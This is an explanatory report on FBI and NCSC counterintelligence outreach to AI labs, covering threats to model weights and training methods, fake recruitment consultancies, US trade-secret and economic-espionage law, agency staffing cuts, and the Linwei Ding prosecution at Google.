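# FBI counterintelligence outreach to AI labs and its effect on hiring and staffing

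## What is counterintelligence outreach, and why are AI companies now among its audiences?

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping spying by foreign states. Much of it is secret, but part of it is outreach to people outside government. Officials tell companies, universities and individual researchers that a foreign intelligence service may be interested in them, describe how such services operate, and suggest precautions. In the United States, two of the main agencies that do this are the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the far smaller National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC). Their audience now includes the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the advice is about whom a company hires, what it lets employees see, and who might approach them.

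A video the FBI released in 2026 is typical of this outreach. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, it features Roman Rozhavsky, head of the bureau's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, who explains that foreign intelligence officers have largely given up the methods of spy films and now recruit online. They set up consulting companies fronted by AI-generated personas and offer Americans paid work. The first job is harmless, perhaps a research paper or a policy analysis, but later jobs call for classified data or company secrets. Other foreign actors use stolen identities to get remote jobs at US companies, while accomplices in the United States supply computers and network connections that hide the workers' locations.

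An AI company's head of security who watches this will find some of the response easy. Steptoe recommends training staff to recognise and report suspicious consulting offers, which costs little and offends nobody. Hiring is harder because Rozhavsky describes methods, while the company must judge individual applicants, many of them born abroad. It has to decide whether the warning is a reason to treat any of them differently, and on what grounds. A nervous recruiter might notice a false identity, an undeclared second job, a brother in Beijing or a Chinese passport, but these differ enormously in what they reveal about a person and in what the law lets an employer do about them.

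Very little of the communication between the agencies and the labs is public. The record consists mostly of published warnings, court cases, congressional documents and press reports based on unnamed sources.

### The FBI and the NCSC

The FBI is both a law-enforcement agency and an intelligence agency. It investigates, makes arrests and has field offices around the country, including one in San Francisco. A company that suspects someone has stolen its secrets will usually call the FBI. The FBI may also warn a company about foreign spies and later investigate one of that company's employees.

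The NCSC handles strategy, coordination and advice, and makes no arrests. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. *Safeguarding Academia*, an NCSC bulletin for universities, describes the center's outreach as raising awareness of threats and promoting good practice among government agencies, industry and academia. Its director, George "Wes" Street, gave a similar account in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Questions for George Wesley Street* (2025), and included public warnings in the mission. Defense One (2025) reported that the center also combines intelligence from across the government into a picture of whole espionage campaigns, such as Chinese efforts to recruit scientists and technical workers. A bill now before Congress, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence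 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would state explicitly in law that the Director of National Intelligence has no police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers.

Street took over in September 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Welcomes George W. Street* (2025), and ODNI's undated list of its leaders names him as director. The size of his staff is much less clear. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reports that ODNI had nearly 1,850 employees when Tulsi Gabbard, then its head, announced a plan in August 2025 to cut almost half of them. Former officials told Defense One that an earlier reorganisation had already reduced the NCSC's leadership from six senior directors and assistant directors to one acting director, and that more cuts were coming. Another version of the story, in Government Executive (2025), says five rather than six.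 Both versions rely on anonymous officials and count only senior posts, so they don't show how many people still write bulletins or visit companies.

The cuts continued into 2026. In July the acting intelligence chief, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% staff reduction across ODNI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). By November the new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some dismissed employees to come back, according to an NBC News report excerpted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). None of these figures is for the NCSC alone. The budget is a second, rough indication of the cuts. The Senate bill would authorise $568 million for the management account of the Director of National Intelligence, about 16% less than the $679 million in the previous year's law. Both amounts exclude additional classified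 sums.

The center's legal position has changed less than its staffing. A counterintelligence reform title in the House version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* would have established a new National Counterintelligence Center. Congress left that title out of the law it enacted in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). In July 2026, the House intelligence committee approved a fiscal 2027 bill that again includes counterintelligence reforms (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*).

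Meanwhile, senators have given the shrinking office more work. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 5 August, that it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in how the government engages leading AI firms on counterintelligence risks. It directed the NCSC's director and the FBI's head of counterintelligence to draw up a joint strategy for briefing AI companies and hearing from them. If the committee is right, outreach to the labs was still patchy in the summer of 2026, despite the public warnings.

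### What an AI lab has to protect

During the Cold War, most sensitive American technology sat in government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small circle of defence contractors. Much of it now belongs to private companies whose employees travel, publish, change jobs and work with outside contractors. This shift is the central argument of *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony that Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, gave to the House intelligence committee in summer 2026. He was arguing for a larger government role, and he opened with an imagined war over Taiwan in which China uses a stolen American model. His reasoning establishes that foreign services have a strong motive to target AI labs, but not how often they try or succeed.

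The best-known asset is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive but is large enough that a company might notice someone moving it across a network. Because weights are stored as files, a company can do much to protect them with computer security, by encrypting them, limiting who can access them and monitoring network traffic. An insider with the right access can still defeat these measures.

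Unlike model weights, training methods can be carried in an employee's memory. They include the mix of data, the order of the training stages, the settings that keep a huge training run from failing, and the knowledge of which expensive experiments led nowhere. A single finding may fit in a few lines of code or one spoken sentence. An engineer who has spent two years on the work remembers much of it, and no access log will show that knowledge leaving the building. The methods may also be worth more than the weights to a competent rival, because they help it build its next model, whereas stolen weights give it only one model that will become outdated.

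Chip and data-centre designs fall in between. The drawings are files, but manufacturing a chip or running a cluster of many thousands of processors reliably takes experience that the drawings leave out. Feith makes this point about the semiconductor industry, where he expects Beijing to pursue "the people, processes, designs, and manufacturing knowledge" behind whatever it cannot buy. Another kind of information is a lab's plans, such as what it will release and when, which research it is betting on, and how many chips it has ordered. A friendly stranger at a conference can learn these through elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in ordinary conversation.

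So people are targets as well as computers, because they know the methods, designs and plans. The NCSC argues in *Safeguarding Academia* that foreign adversaries may value top talent more than the technology itself.

Outsiders can get at a lab's secrets without an insider through distillation, which means sending a model a great many questions, collecting the answers and training another model on them. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI warned that AI companies based in China were doing this to American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Stricter employee vetting does not stop a customer from doing this through ten thousand fake accounts. Feith treats distillation, hacking and insiders as three threats that each need their own defences.

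### Spies, thieves and people who change jobs

Official warnings about staff tend to run together three quite different events.

The first is state espionage, in which a foreign government plants someone in a company or recruits someone already there. The fake consultancies in the FBI video are an attempt at recruitment, and job applicants with false identities may be an attempt at planting. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, before its stock-market listing in November 2026, told investors it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of it. The company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff after they join. Firms have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so the warning about pressure proves little.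 The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that had already happened, although it doesn't link the applicants to any particular country.

The second is commercial theft, in which an engineer copies files and takes them to a rival or uses them to found a start-up. Both companies may be in San Francisco, with no government involved. When the start-up is in Shanghai, the case looks like espionage, and sometimes it is, but the engineer may only want to make money.

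A lawful departure, by contrast, involves no theft. A researcher resigns, returns the laptop and accepts a job in Shenzhen, taking only skill and experience. Governments may still regard this as a serious loss. The NCSC calls it "talent poaching" and urges scientists to consider what their choice of employer means for the country. It is also not a crime to join a talent programme, a state scheme that pays scientists abroad to bring their skills or research home. The NCSC acknowledges this in the same bulletin but warns that hiding such ties from an employer or a funding agency can break the law.

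The bulletin shows how easily the categories blur. Under the heading of talent poaching, the NCSC describes a South Korean consulting firm that offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour and turned out to be a front for the Chinese military. Under the same heading, it describes a Chinese recruitment centre that offered a materials expert at a US government laboratory subsidised housing, schooling for the family and $550,000 a year in research funds. The military front company is clearly a matter for counterintelligence, but the second case, as the NCSC describes it, is a generous job offer from a government-backed body. The bulletin also covers the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, whom a jury convicted in 2021 of lying to federal authorities about his Chinese affiliations. He moved to a Chinese university in 2025, after serving his sentence, and the bulletin mentions no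 offence in the move.

The difference matters to a company because each problem has a different remedy. Checking identities properly can catch a planted applicant, and logging who copies which files can catch a thief. Neither will keep a researcher who has a better offer, and non-compete agreements are almost always void in California, where several of the leading labs have their headquarters. Better pay, more interesting research or help with a visa might work. A lab that treats all three cases as "the foreign threat" is likely to choose the wrong remedy and to start suspecting colleagues who have job offers abroad.

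### The two theft statutes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 put state espionage and commercial theft of trade secrets in separate sections of the federal code. Under both, prosecutors must prove that the information was a trade secret, meaning that it had value because others did not know it and that its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. They must also prove that the defendant knowingly stole it, copied it without permission, or received it knowing that someone else had done so.

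For trade secret theft under 18 U.S.C. 1832, prosecutors must also show that the defendant meant to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. They do not have to prove any link to a foreign government. The maximum prison term is ten years.

Economic espionage, under 18 U.S.C. 1831, carries up to fifteen years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a foreign agent. They do not have to show harm to the owner or commercial benefit. A foreign instrumentality is, roughly, an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs.

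This last element makes cases difficult to prove. If an engineer downloads confidential files and founds a company in Shenzhen, an American court can obtain the download logs, the employment contract and the start-up's business plan, which together may well be enough to prove trade secret theft. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also connect the engineer's own intentions to a state. The evidence might be an application for government funding, messages to an official, or a pitch that promises to serve national policy. Much of that material is likely to be abroad, and some may exist only as secret intelligence that the agencies would rather not produce in open court. A start-up can also help a country's economy without its founder intending to benefit the government. A jury nevertheless convicted the former Google engineer Leon Ding of both offences in January 2026, though that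 verdict was not the last ruling in the case.

The Senate bill for fiscal 2027 would loosen these requirements. It would replace the intention to "benefit" a foreign government with an intention to give one "any advantage" or to cause the United States any injury or disadvantage. Any enterprise domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea would count as a foreign instrumentality, whoever owned it. The bill would also make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly send a trade secret out of the country without authorisation, and prosecutors would not have to prove who gained.

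The committee presumably finds the present wording too hard to satisfy. Besides easing the burden of proof, the change could expose an engineer who stole for a private company in Shenzhen, with no official involved, to the espionage charge because of where the company is based. Much of the legal distinction between espionage and ordinary trade secret theft would disappear for four countries. A lawful departure would remain outside both statutes, since general skill is not a trade secret. But a memorised secret can still be one, and the boundary is hard to draw for training methods that one person can remember.

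### Timeline to the start of December 2026

- July 2015: The FBI launches a national campaign to warn companies about economic espionage.
- November 2018: The Justice Department starts the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage and related offences.
- February 2022: The department ends the China Initiative.
- August 2025: Gabbard announces the plan to cut ODNI, the NCSC's parent office, by almost half.
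- September 2025: Street becomes director of the NCSC.
- December 2025: Congress enacts the fiscal 2026 intelligence law without the proposed National Counterintelligence Center.
- January 2026: A jury convicts Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft.
- April 2026: The White House accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.
- June 2026: The FBI warns officials, soldiers, academics and others with sensitive knowledge about tempting online job offers from Chinese military intelligence, according to Anadolu Agency's *FBI, devlet görevlilerinden Çin istihbaratına karşı dikkatli olmalarını istedi*.
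- July 2026: Pulte announces the 30% staff reduction at ODNI.
- August 2026: The Senate Intelligence Committee directs the NCSC and the FBI to plan joint outreach to AI companies.
- September 2026: The NSA, CISA and the FBI issue their warning on distillation.
- November 2026: The Financial Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from US intelligence agencies, as Constantin relays.

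## How do government warnings reach an AI company?

Until the early 2000s, FBI counterintelligence agents mostly hunted people who had already infiltrated a government office or a company. In 2002 a small group under Assistant Director David Szady moved the bureau towards blocking or trapping foreign agents early, according to The Bulwark. Early action depends on outsiders. An engineer who gets a strange job offer will usually know about it long before any FBI agent does, so the bureau needs engineers to recognise such offers and know whom to call.

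Officials warn AI companies through channels ranging from public web pages to private conversations about a single employee. They can generally say more to a smaller audience, but its members are less free to pass on what they hear.

### The channels

Bulletins and films reach the most people. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) publishes short papers in a series called Safeguarding Our Future, and anyone can ask to join its mailing list. In March 2026 the center wrote about weaknesses in commercial electronic locks, and in April about "non-traditional collectors", the official term for people who gather information for a state without being intelligence officers, such as students, researchers or business travellers.

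The FBI also makes films. *The Company Man* (2015) dramatises an attempt to buy a manufacturer's secrets from an employee. In *The Nevernight Connection* (2020), which the bureau made with the NCSC, a foreign service uses a fake profile on a networking site to recruit a former official. Because foreign intelligence officers can watch these films, officials leave out anything that would reveal what they know about current operations, so a lab won't learn from a film or bulletin that somebody is interested in its own staff.

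FBI field offices have coordinators whose job is to know the local companies. A coordinator gives talks, passes on reports and, probably most usefully, gives companies a familiar person to contact when something goes wrong.

Warnings can also reach companies through two membership bodies. InfraGard, which began in Cleveland in 1996, is for individuals who work in power, finance, communications and other critical infrastructure, and the FBI checks applicants before admitting them. The Domestic Security Alliance Council, which dates from 2005, is for the security chiefs of large companies, and the FBI runs it with the Department of Homeland Security. Members of such bodies get reports that the agencies don't publish, often with a colour code that shows who else may see them. Recipients can share green reports with the wider professional community, amber reports only with people in their organisation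 and its clients who need them, and red reports with no one else.

Vetting has proved difficult for InfraGard itself. In December 2022 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the FBI had approved a membership application from a hacker who used a real chief executive's name and personal details. The hacker then offered the contact details of more than 80,000 members for sale.

In a closed briefing, officials talk to a company's executives in private. It is called a defensive briefing if the purpose is to warn them that a foreign service may be targeting them or their company. The material is usually unclassified because most executives have no security clearance, but officials can describe a recent case without naming the victim, answer questions and suggest which of the company's projects are likely to attract attention. The gap in government engagement that the Senate Intelligence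 Committee described in August 2026 probably matters most here, because a lab that gets no briefing has to rely on the web pages.

A classified briefing can also identify the foreign service involved and sometimes explain how the agencies learned of its interest. The listener needs a clearance, which is the government's decision that a person may see secret material, and a work-related need to know that particular secret. A cleared head of security may learn that a foreign service is studying the lab's chip team, yet be unable to tell the uncleared head of recruitment why hiring for that team has to change. Agencies sometimes provide a tear line, a short unclassified version of a secret report that the recipient may pass on, but it leaves out much of the detail that made the report convincing.

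Finally, the FBI may talk to a company about one named employee. If a foreign service seems to be courting an engineer, agents may tell the engineer, directly or through the company. If they suspect the engineer of spying, they may tell the company nothing, because a manager who knew might act differently and alert the engineer. Or they may ask the company to preserve records and leave the engineer's access unchanged while they watch. The FBI doesn't decide whether anyone keeps a job, but a company that learns an employee's name from the FBI has a strong incentive to act on it, perhaps without having seen any evidence.

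### What the public warnings advise about staff

Few of the recent public warnings were written with AI labs in mind.

| Date | Warning | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Meeting of five countries' security chiefs in Silicon Valley | Technology executives |
| October 2024 | Secure Innovation guides | Emerging technology companies and their investors |
| April 2025 | Guidance on deceptive online recruitment | Current and former federal employees |
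| August 2025 | *Safeguarding Academia* | Universities |
| September 2025 | *Safeguarding Western Tech Startups* | Start-up founders |
| Spring 2026 | FBI video on virtual recruitment | Companies and government bodies |
| June 2026 | Joint bulletin on networking sites | People with access to classified information |
| June 2026 | Seizure of 13 fake consulting sites | Current and former holders of security clearances |

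As of September 2026, no title on the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's list of publications named AI companies, although the space industry has had its own bulletin since August 2023. The September 2026 warning on distillation, which Townsend reported, concerns the labs but not their staff.

The 2023 meeting of the domestic security chiefs of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) came closest to addressing the labs directly. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* calls the meeting unprecedented and presents the Secure Innovation guides as its follow-up. The guides include worked scenarios and separate advice on travel and on due diligence, all of which a young AI company could use. The 2025 start-up bulletin is narrower and not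 much help to a recruiter. According to ExecutiveGov's *Western Tech Startups Urged to Guard Against Exploitation in International Pitch Competitions*, American and Canadian agencies wrote it to protect founders who pitch at competitions abroad.

The NCSC's bulletin for universities says more about staff. It lists AI first among the fields in which China tries to recruit American experts. It also states that the NCSC's concern is China's government, ruling party and intelligence services, and that Chinese people and Chinese Americans are often their victims. Its definition of a foreign talent programme covers recruits of any citizenship or national origin, and its main remedy is for people to tell their employer about talent-programme membership and foreign contracts. A lab could apply that rule to every employee without singling anyone out.

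The warnings about online recruitment are mostly for people with government secrets. In April 2025 the NCSC, the FBI and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at defence contractors, warned that foreign intelligence entities, particularly in China, were posing as consulting firms, corporate recruiters and policy institutes. These entities were looking for people with federal backgrounds who might need a new job, according to the American Hospital Association's *Agencies issue guidance on navigating deceptive online recruitment*.

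The Five Eyes agencies repeated the message together on 3 June 2026. The FBI, Britain's MI5 and the others said Chinese spies were using professional networking sites to recruit people with access to classified information, according to the South China Morning Post's *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's commentary *China’s LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) calls the joint bulletin unprecedented. It was unusual, particularly when several of the five countries were trying to improve relations with Beijing.

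The seizures later that month provide the most detail about how the fake recruiters work. According to the Justice Department, the group had been setting up sham consulting firms since November 2023, such as Centrik Global Consulting and Gulf Peace Foundation. It advertised vague jobs like "Senior Analyst" on hiring platforms including Upwork and Wellfound, which is popular with start-ups. The recruiters used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and had applicants sign contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the firms look real. They paid well for research reports, then pressed for "insider" information. They used Telegram and other encrypted apps to communicate and cryptocurrency to hide where the money came from.

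Officials were more certain about who was behind the sites than they legally needed to be to seize them. To seize a website, investigators need only show a judge probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. The affidavit cites bribery of current and former officials, identity theft and money laundering, but not economic espionage. The press release's headline refers to "suspected" Chinese agents, but Rozhavsky, the FBI's counterintelligence chief, attributes the sites to China's intelligence services without qualification. The people behind the sites have denied that any foreign government was involved.

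None of this is evidence that the same group approached anyone at an AI lab. The warning signs are still useful to a lab, because a fake consultancy could ask about training methods as easily as about Taiwan policy. In the spring video, Rozhavsky extended the warning to source code and research data. Steptoe suggests that companies also train their contractors, including those working abroad.

DCSA's advice to defence contractors is harder to apply at AI labs. DCSA says résumés sent to companies cleared for secret work made up 28% of all reported attempts to collect information, more than any other method. An official there described the new front line as "the inbox and the HR department". But a résumé from a foreign engineer who wants a job looks much like one sent for an intelligence service, and the figure counts what contractors reported, whatever the applicant's real purpose. An application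 from abroad stands out at a contractor, which generally needs American citizens for classified work, but AI labs receive such applications every day.

In a late October 2026 bulletin, the NCSC urged "thorough vetting". A recruiter could take that to mean checking that an applicant's degree is real and that the face on the video call matches the passport. A more nervous recruiter might ask about relatives in China, which would do little against fake remote workers who apply under stolen American identities.

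### An engineer reports an odd approach

In a hypothetical case, a consultant in Singapore messages an engineer who works on training methods at a San Francisco lab and offers $1,500 for a short paper on AI trends, using only public sources. The engineer writes it and is paid within a day. The consultant then asks for an "insider" view of how labs choose their training data and suggests moving to Telegram. At this point the engineer, a little embarrassed about the first paper, fills in the company's reporting form.

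The lab's security team first finds out what the engineer has already sent and whether any of it was confidential. They save the messages, look up the registration date of the consultancy's website, search for the profile photograph elsewhere and ask whether colleagues have had similar offers. None of these checks requires asking about the engineer's family origins. The team also tells the engineer to stop replying. The offer may be innocent, because expert networks, which pay specialists to share their knowledge with investors, send similar messages. The sender might also be a commercial rival seeking information.

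Most reports of suspicious contacts probably lead to little. In fiscal 2025, cleared contractors and universities filed more than 22,000 of them, while DCSA identified roughly 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology, according to Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

But if the photograph turns out to be AI-generated and two colleagues have had the same offer, the lab has to decide whether to call the FBI. No general law requires it to. Steptoe advises companies to decide in advance when to involve outside lawyers or law enforcement, and argues that early contact brings real-time help and demonstrates cooperation. The lab's lawyers may be less keen, because once agents take up the matter, the company no longer controls its pace and internal records could come out in court.

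If the lab does call, an agent searches the FBI's files for the names, the web address and the payment account. The agent may open an assessment, the lowest level of FBI inquiry, which needs an authorised purpose but no factual basis for suspecting a crime. The agent will probably want to interview the engineer, who can decline or bring a lawyer. The company's lawyer represents the company, not the engineer, which matters if the engineer has already accepted $1,500.

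In return, the agent may be able to tell the lab that other people have reported the same website, or share related addresses that the lab should block. The agent can also offer the staff a briefing. The agent usually can't explain how the bureau connects the website to a foreign service, since that could expose an informant or an intercepted message. Federal rules forbid agents to reveal what happens before a grand jury, and the Privacy Act limits what the FBI may disclose from its files about citizens and permanent residents. Often the agent won't even confirm that an investigation exists. If the lab hears nothing more, it can't tell whether the consultant was harmless or the FBI is now watching closely.

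An engineer in Google's AI division told The New York Times about a similar approach by a woman at a New York gym in 2026. She claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team and later learned that she was most likely a spy, according to Prokerala. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper, but that doesn't show who concluded she was likely a spy or on what evidence.

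The invented case could also be worse if the agent, while asking about the consultant, asks whether a particular colleague works on the same team. The reason may be dull, such as a similar name in an old file. The lab's managers will still remember the question, and the agent probably can't tell them whether to worry.

### Fewer people to give the warnings

The FBI can give a good answer only if someone there has time to check. NPR reported in October 2026 that counterintelligence squads in many field offices were at 50 to 60 percent of their normal strength, which the FBI denied.

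Other figures make a shortage plausible but don't settle the dispute. In 2025 Senator Mark Warner obtained FBI data showing that nearly a quarter of the bureau's roughly 13,000 agents were assigned to immigration enforcement, and more than 40% in the largest field offices, according to the Daily Herald's *A quarter of FBI agents are assigned to immigration enforcement*. The Intercept (2026) gives a larger figure of 6,500 FBI personnel in September 2025, but it counts anyone who spent at least an hour a day on immigration matters. Neither count shows how many came from counterintelligence.

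The bureau has lost experienced people as well. Most of the dozen or so employees whom Director Kash Patel dismissed over two days in early 2026 worked on counterintelligence, multiple sources told CBS News (*FBI agents fired by Patel worked in counterintelligence*). An FBI spokesman declined to discuss personnel and called the bureau's counterintelligence effort robust. At the Justice Department, which prosecutes counterintelligence cases, many offices of the National Security Division have lost at least half their employees, according to unnamed people in a CNN report that KQ2 carried.

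Patel sees the changes as an improvement. *Patel says FBI has cut bureaucracy, moved 1,000 agents to field offices* (Sorace, 2026) quotes a draft letter in which Patel tells staff that the bureau has made changes they had wanted for years. More agents in the field could in principle help outreach, since the coordinators who know the companies work there. But former senior agents told Marcus that decentralisation and the shift to immigration work have left the FBI poorly equipped for counterintelligence. The NCSC can't easily fill the gap after its own cuts. Only Congress can formally close the center, but officials told Government Executive in September 2025 that the administration could still reduce it to very little.

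The government has also reportedly shut a unit set up for this kind of theft. The Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in early 2023 to keep sensitive technology from hostile states, and it had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Prokerala reports that six people told The New York Times the Trump administration later disbanded it. A White House official neither confirmed nor denied the closure, replying that the administration had taken enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions to protect American technology. The law firm Steptoe still described the strike force as a maturing programme in its spring 2026 note to clients. The note may have been written before any closure, but if a law firm that handles these cases missed one, a company's security chief could easily be unsure whom to call.

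In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others. This differs from protecting a lab's secrets, though the two may overlap. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president also promised willing AI companies help vetting their personnel.

The effect of thinner staffing on the warnings themselves can only be inferred. A bulletin takes little work to write and almost none to send to one more company. But before the FBI can tell a lab that a particular consultancy is a front, someone has to trace payments, compare reports from several firms and get permission to share the result. An FBI short of counterintelligence agents is therefore likely to give fewer specific warnings and rely more on general ones. These tend to identify only a country and a method, so the company has to guess which people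 they concern. The labs might be less affected, since a stretched field office would presumably give them priority over a small chip designer.

Follow-up on false alarms may suffer more. Agents under pressure will pursue the leads that look most serious, and they have little reason to tell a company that a lead came to nothing. In the invented case, the colleague with the similar name needs someone at the FBI to give the company that update.

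## How strong is the evidence that foreign states recruit inside AI labs?

Foreign intelligence services very probably try to recruit people at American AI labs, but nobody has publicly proved that any has succeeded. As of early December 2026, no lab employee appears to stand convicted of spying for a foreign government. The closest case was against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, but a judge overturned the espionage part of the jury's guilty verdict within seven months.

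The best-known cases differ in what a court has established, and in whether a foreign state comes into them at all.

| Person | Company | What a court has established | Link to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google | Seven counts of trade secret theft | A jury found one; the judge ruled the evidence insufficient |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | OpenAI | Nothing yet; he has pleaded not guilty to a recording charge | Prosecutors describe Saudi contacts but have not charged him as an agent |
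| Xuechen Li | xAI | A temporary order in a civil suit, with no finding that he stole anything | None alleged |
| Alice Huang | Nvidia, as an outsider | Nothing | US officials reportedly suspect one; China denies it |

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese national who also goes by Leon, joined Google in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. In spring 2022 he began copying internal documents. He pasted their contents into the notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. A new PDF of pasted text doesn't carry the original file's name or history, which probably helped the copies get past Google's monitoring.

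The totals in news reports vary because they count different things. The government told the court that Ding moved 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, in roughly a year. The more familiar figure of over 2,000 pages counts only the pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets. Those pages dealt with Google's own AI chips, its custom networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

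While Ding was copying material from Google, a young Chinese technology company, Rongshu, offered him the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 he also founded his own firm, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that other defendants had done similar things, though "not quite as blatantly".

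Google missed the copying for a year and a half. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* of March 2024, Google first became suspicious on 2 December 2023, when it detected Ding uploading more files, this time from China to a second personal account. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted the files, but did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its staff then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. They also found footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

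So the logs held the evidence all along, but nobody had a reason to look until Ding advertised himself in public.

The FBI moved quickly after that. Eighteen police officers and agents arrived at Ding's home at about six on a Saturday morning, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress*. Judge Vince Chhabria later excluded what Ding told the officers and agents because they had violated the Miranda rule on informing suspects of their rights, but he allowed the evidence from Ding's devices.

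When agents arrested Ding in March 2024, he faced four counts of trade secret theft and none of espionage (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to 14 counts, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of material.

To prove the espionage counts, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state. They pointed to investor presentations in which he cited China's national policy on AI. They also had his late-2023 application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, in which he said he planned to help China reach internationally competitive computing power, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).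 His lawyer, Grant Fondo, replied that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and that they weren't trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* quotes Fondo telling the jurors that the government was asking them "to speculate".

Jurors convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a tougher line on China, thought it might be a turning point, because such prosecutions had often failed to prove an intent to benefit Beijing directly (FDD, 2026).

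### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case against Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the espionage counts go to trial. He ruled that the statute doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. He also rejected Ding's argument that a defendant must have disclosed the secrets.

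After that ruling, the prosecution still had to address what Ding intended and when. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft ran from May 2022 to April 2023, when he was uploading files. Their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. If he first considered a government customer that September, he had not stolen the files for the government.

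Prosecutors made two arguments against this at a hearing in June 2026. The first was that a reasonable jury could find Ding had planned to partner with state bodies as early as May 2022, though he did not act on the plan until autumn 2023. Chhabria called this a "real stretch". The second was that the theft continued into December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from the cloud to his laptop, and by then he was plainly courting the state. Chhabria answered that the crime was complete in April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury the December download was itself a theft. Fondo said a few sentences at trial could have fixed the problem. If he was right, the espionage counts failed partly because of how prosecutors presented them, which makes the acquittal weaker evidence about Ding's intentions.

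Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts on 29 June and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. In the August order, he found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The distinction between making money off a government and benefiting it is debatable, since a government that buys a supercomputer presumably benefits from it, but the mismatch in dates is harder to dispute.

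Judge Chhabria also thought Ding too inept for the role, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He acknowledged that overturning a jury is unusual, describing this as "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

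The Senate's proposed wording would treat any enterprise domiciled in China as an arm of the state. Zhisuan would have counted as one under that wording, so the result might have been different.

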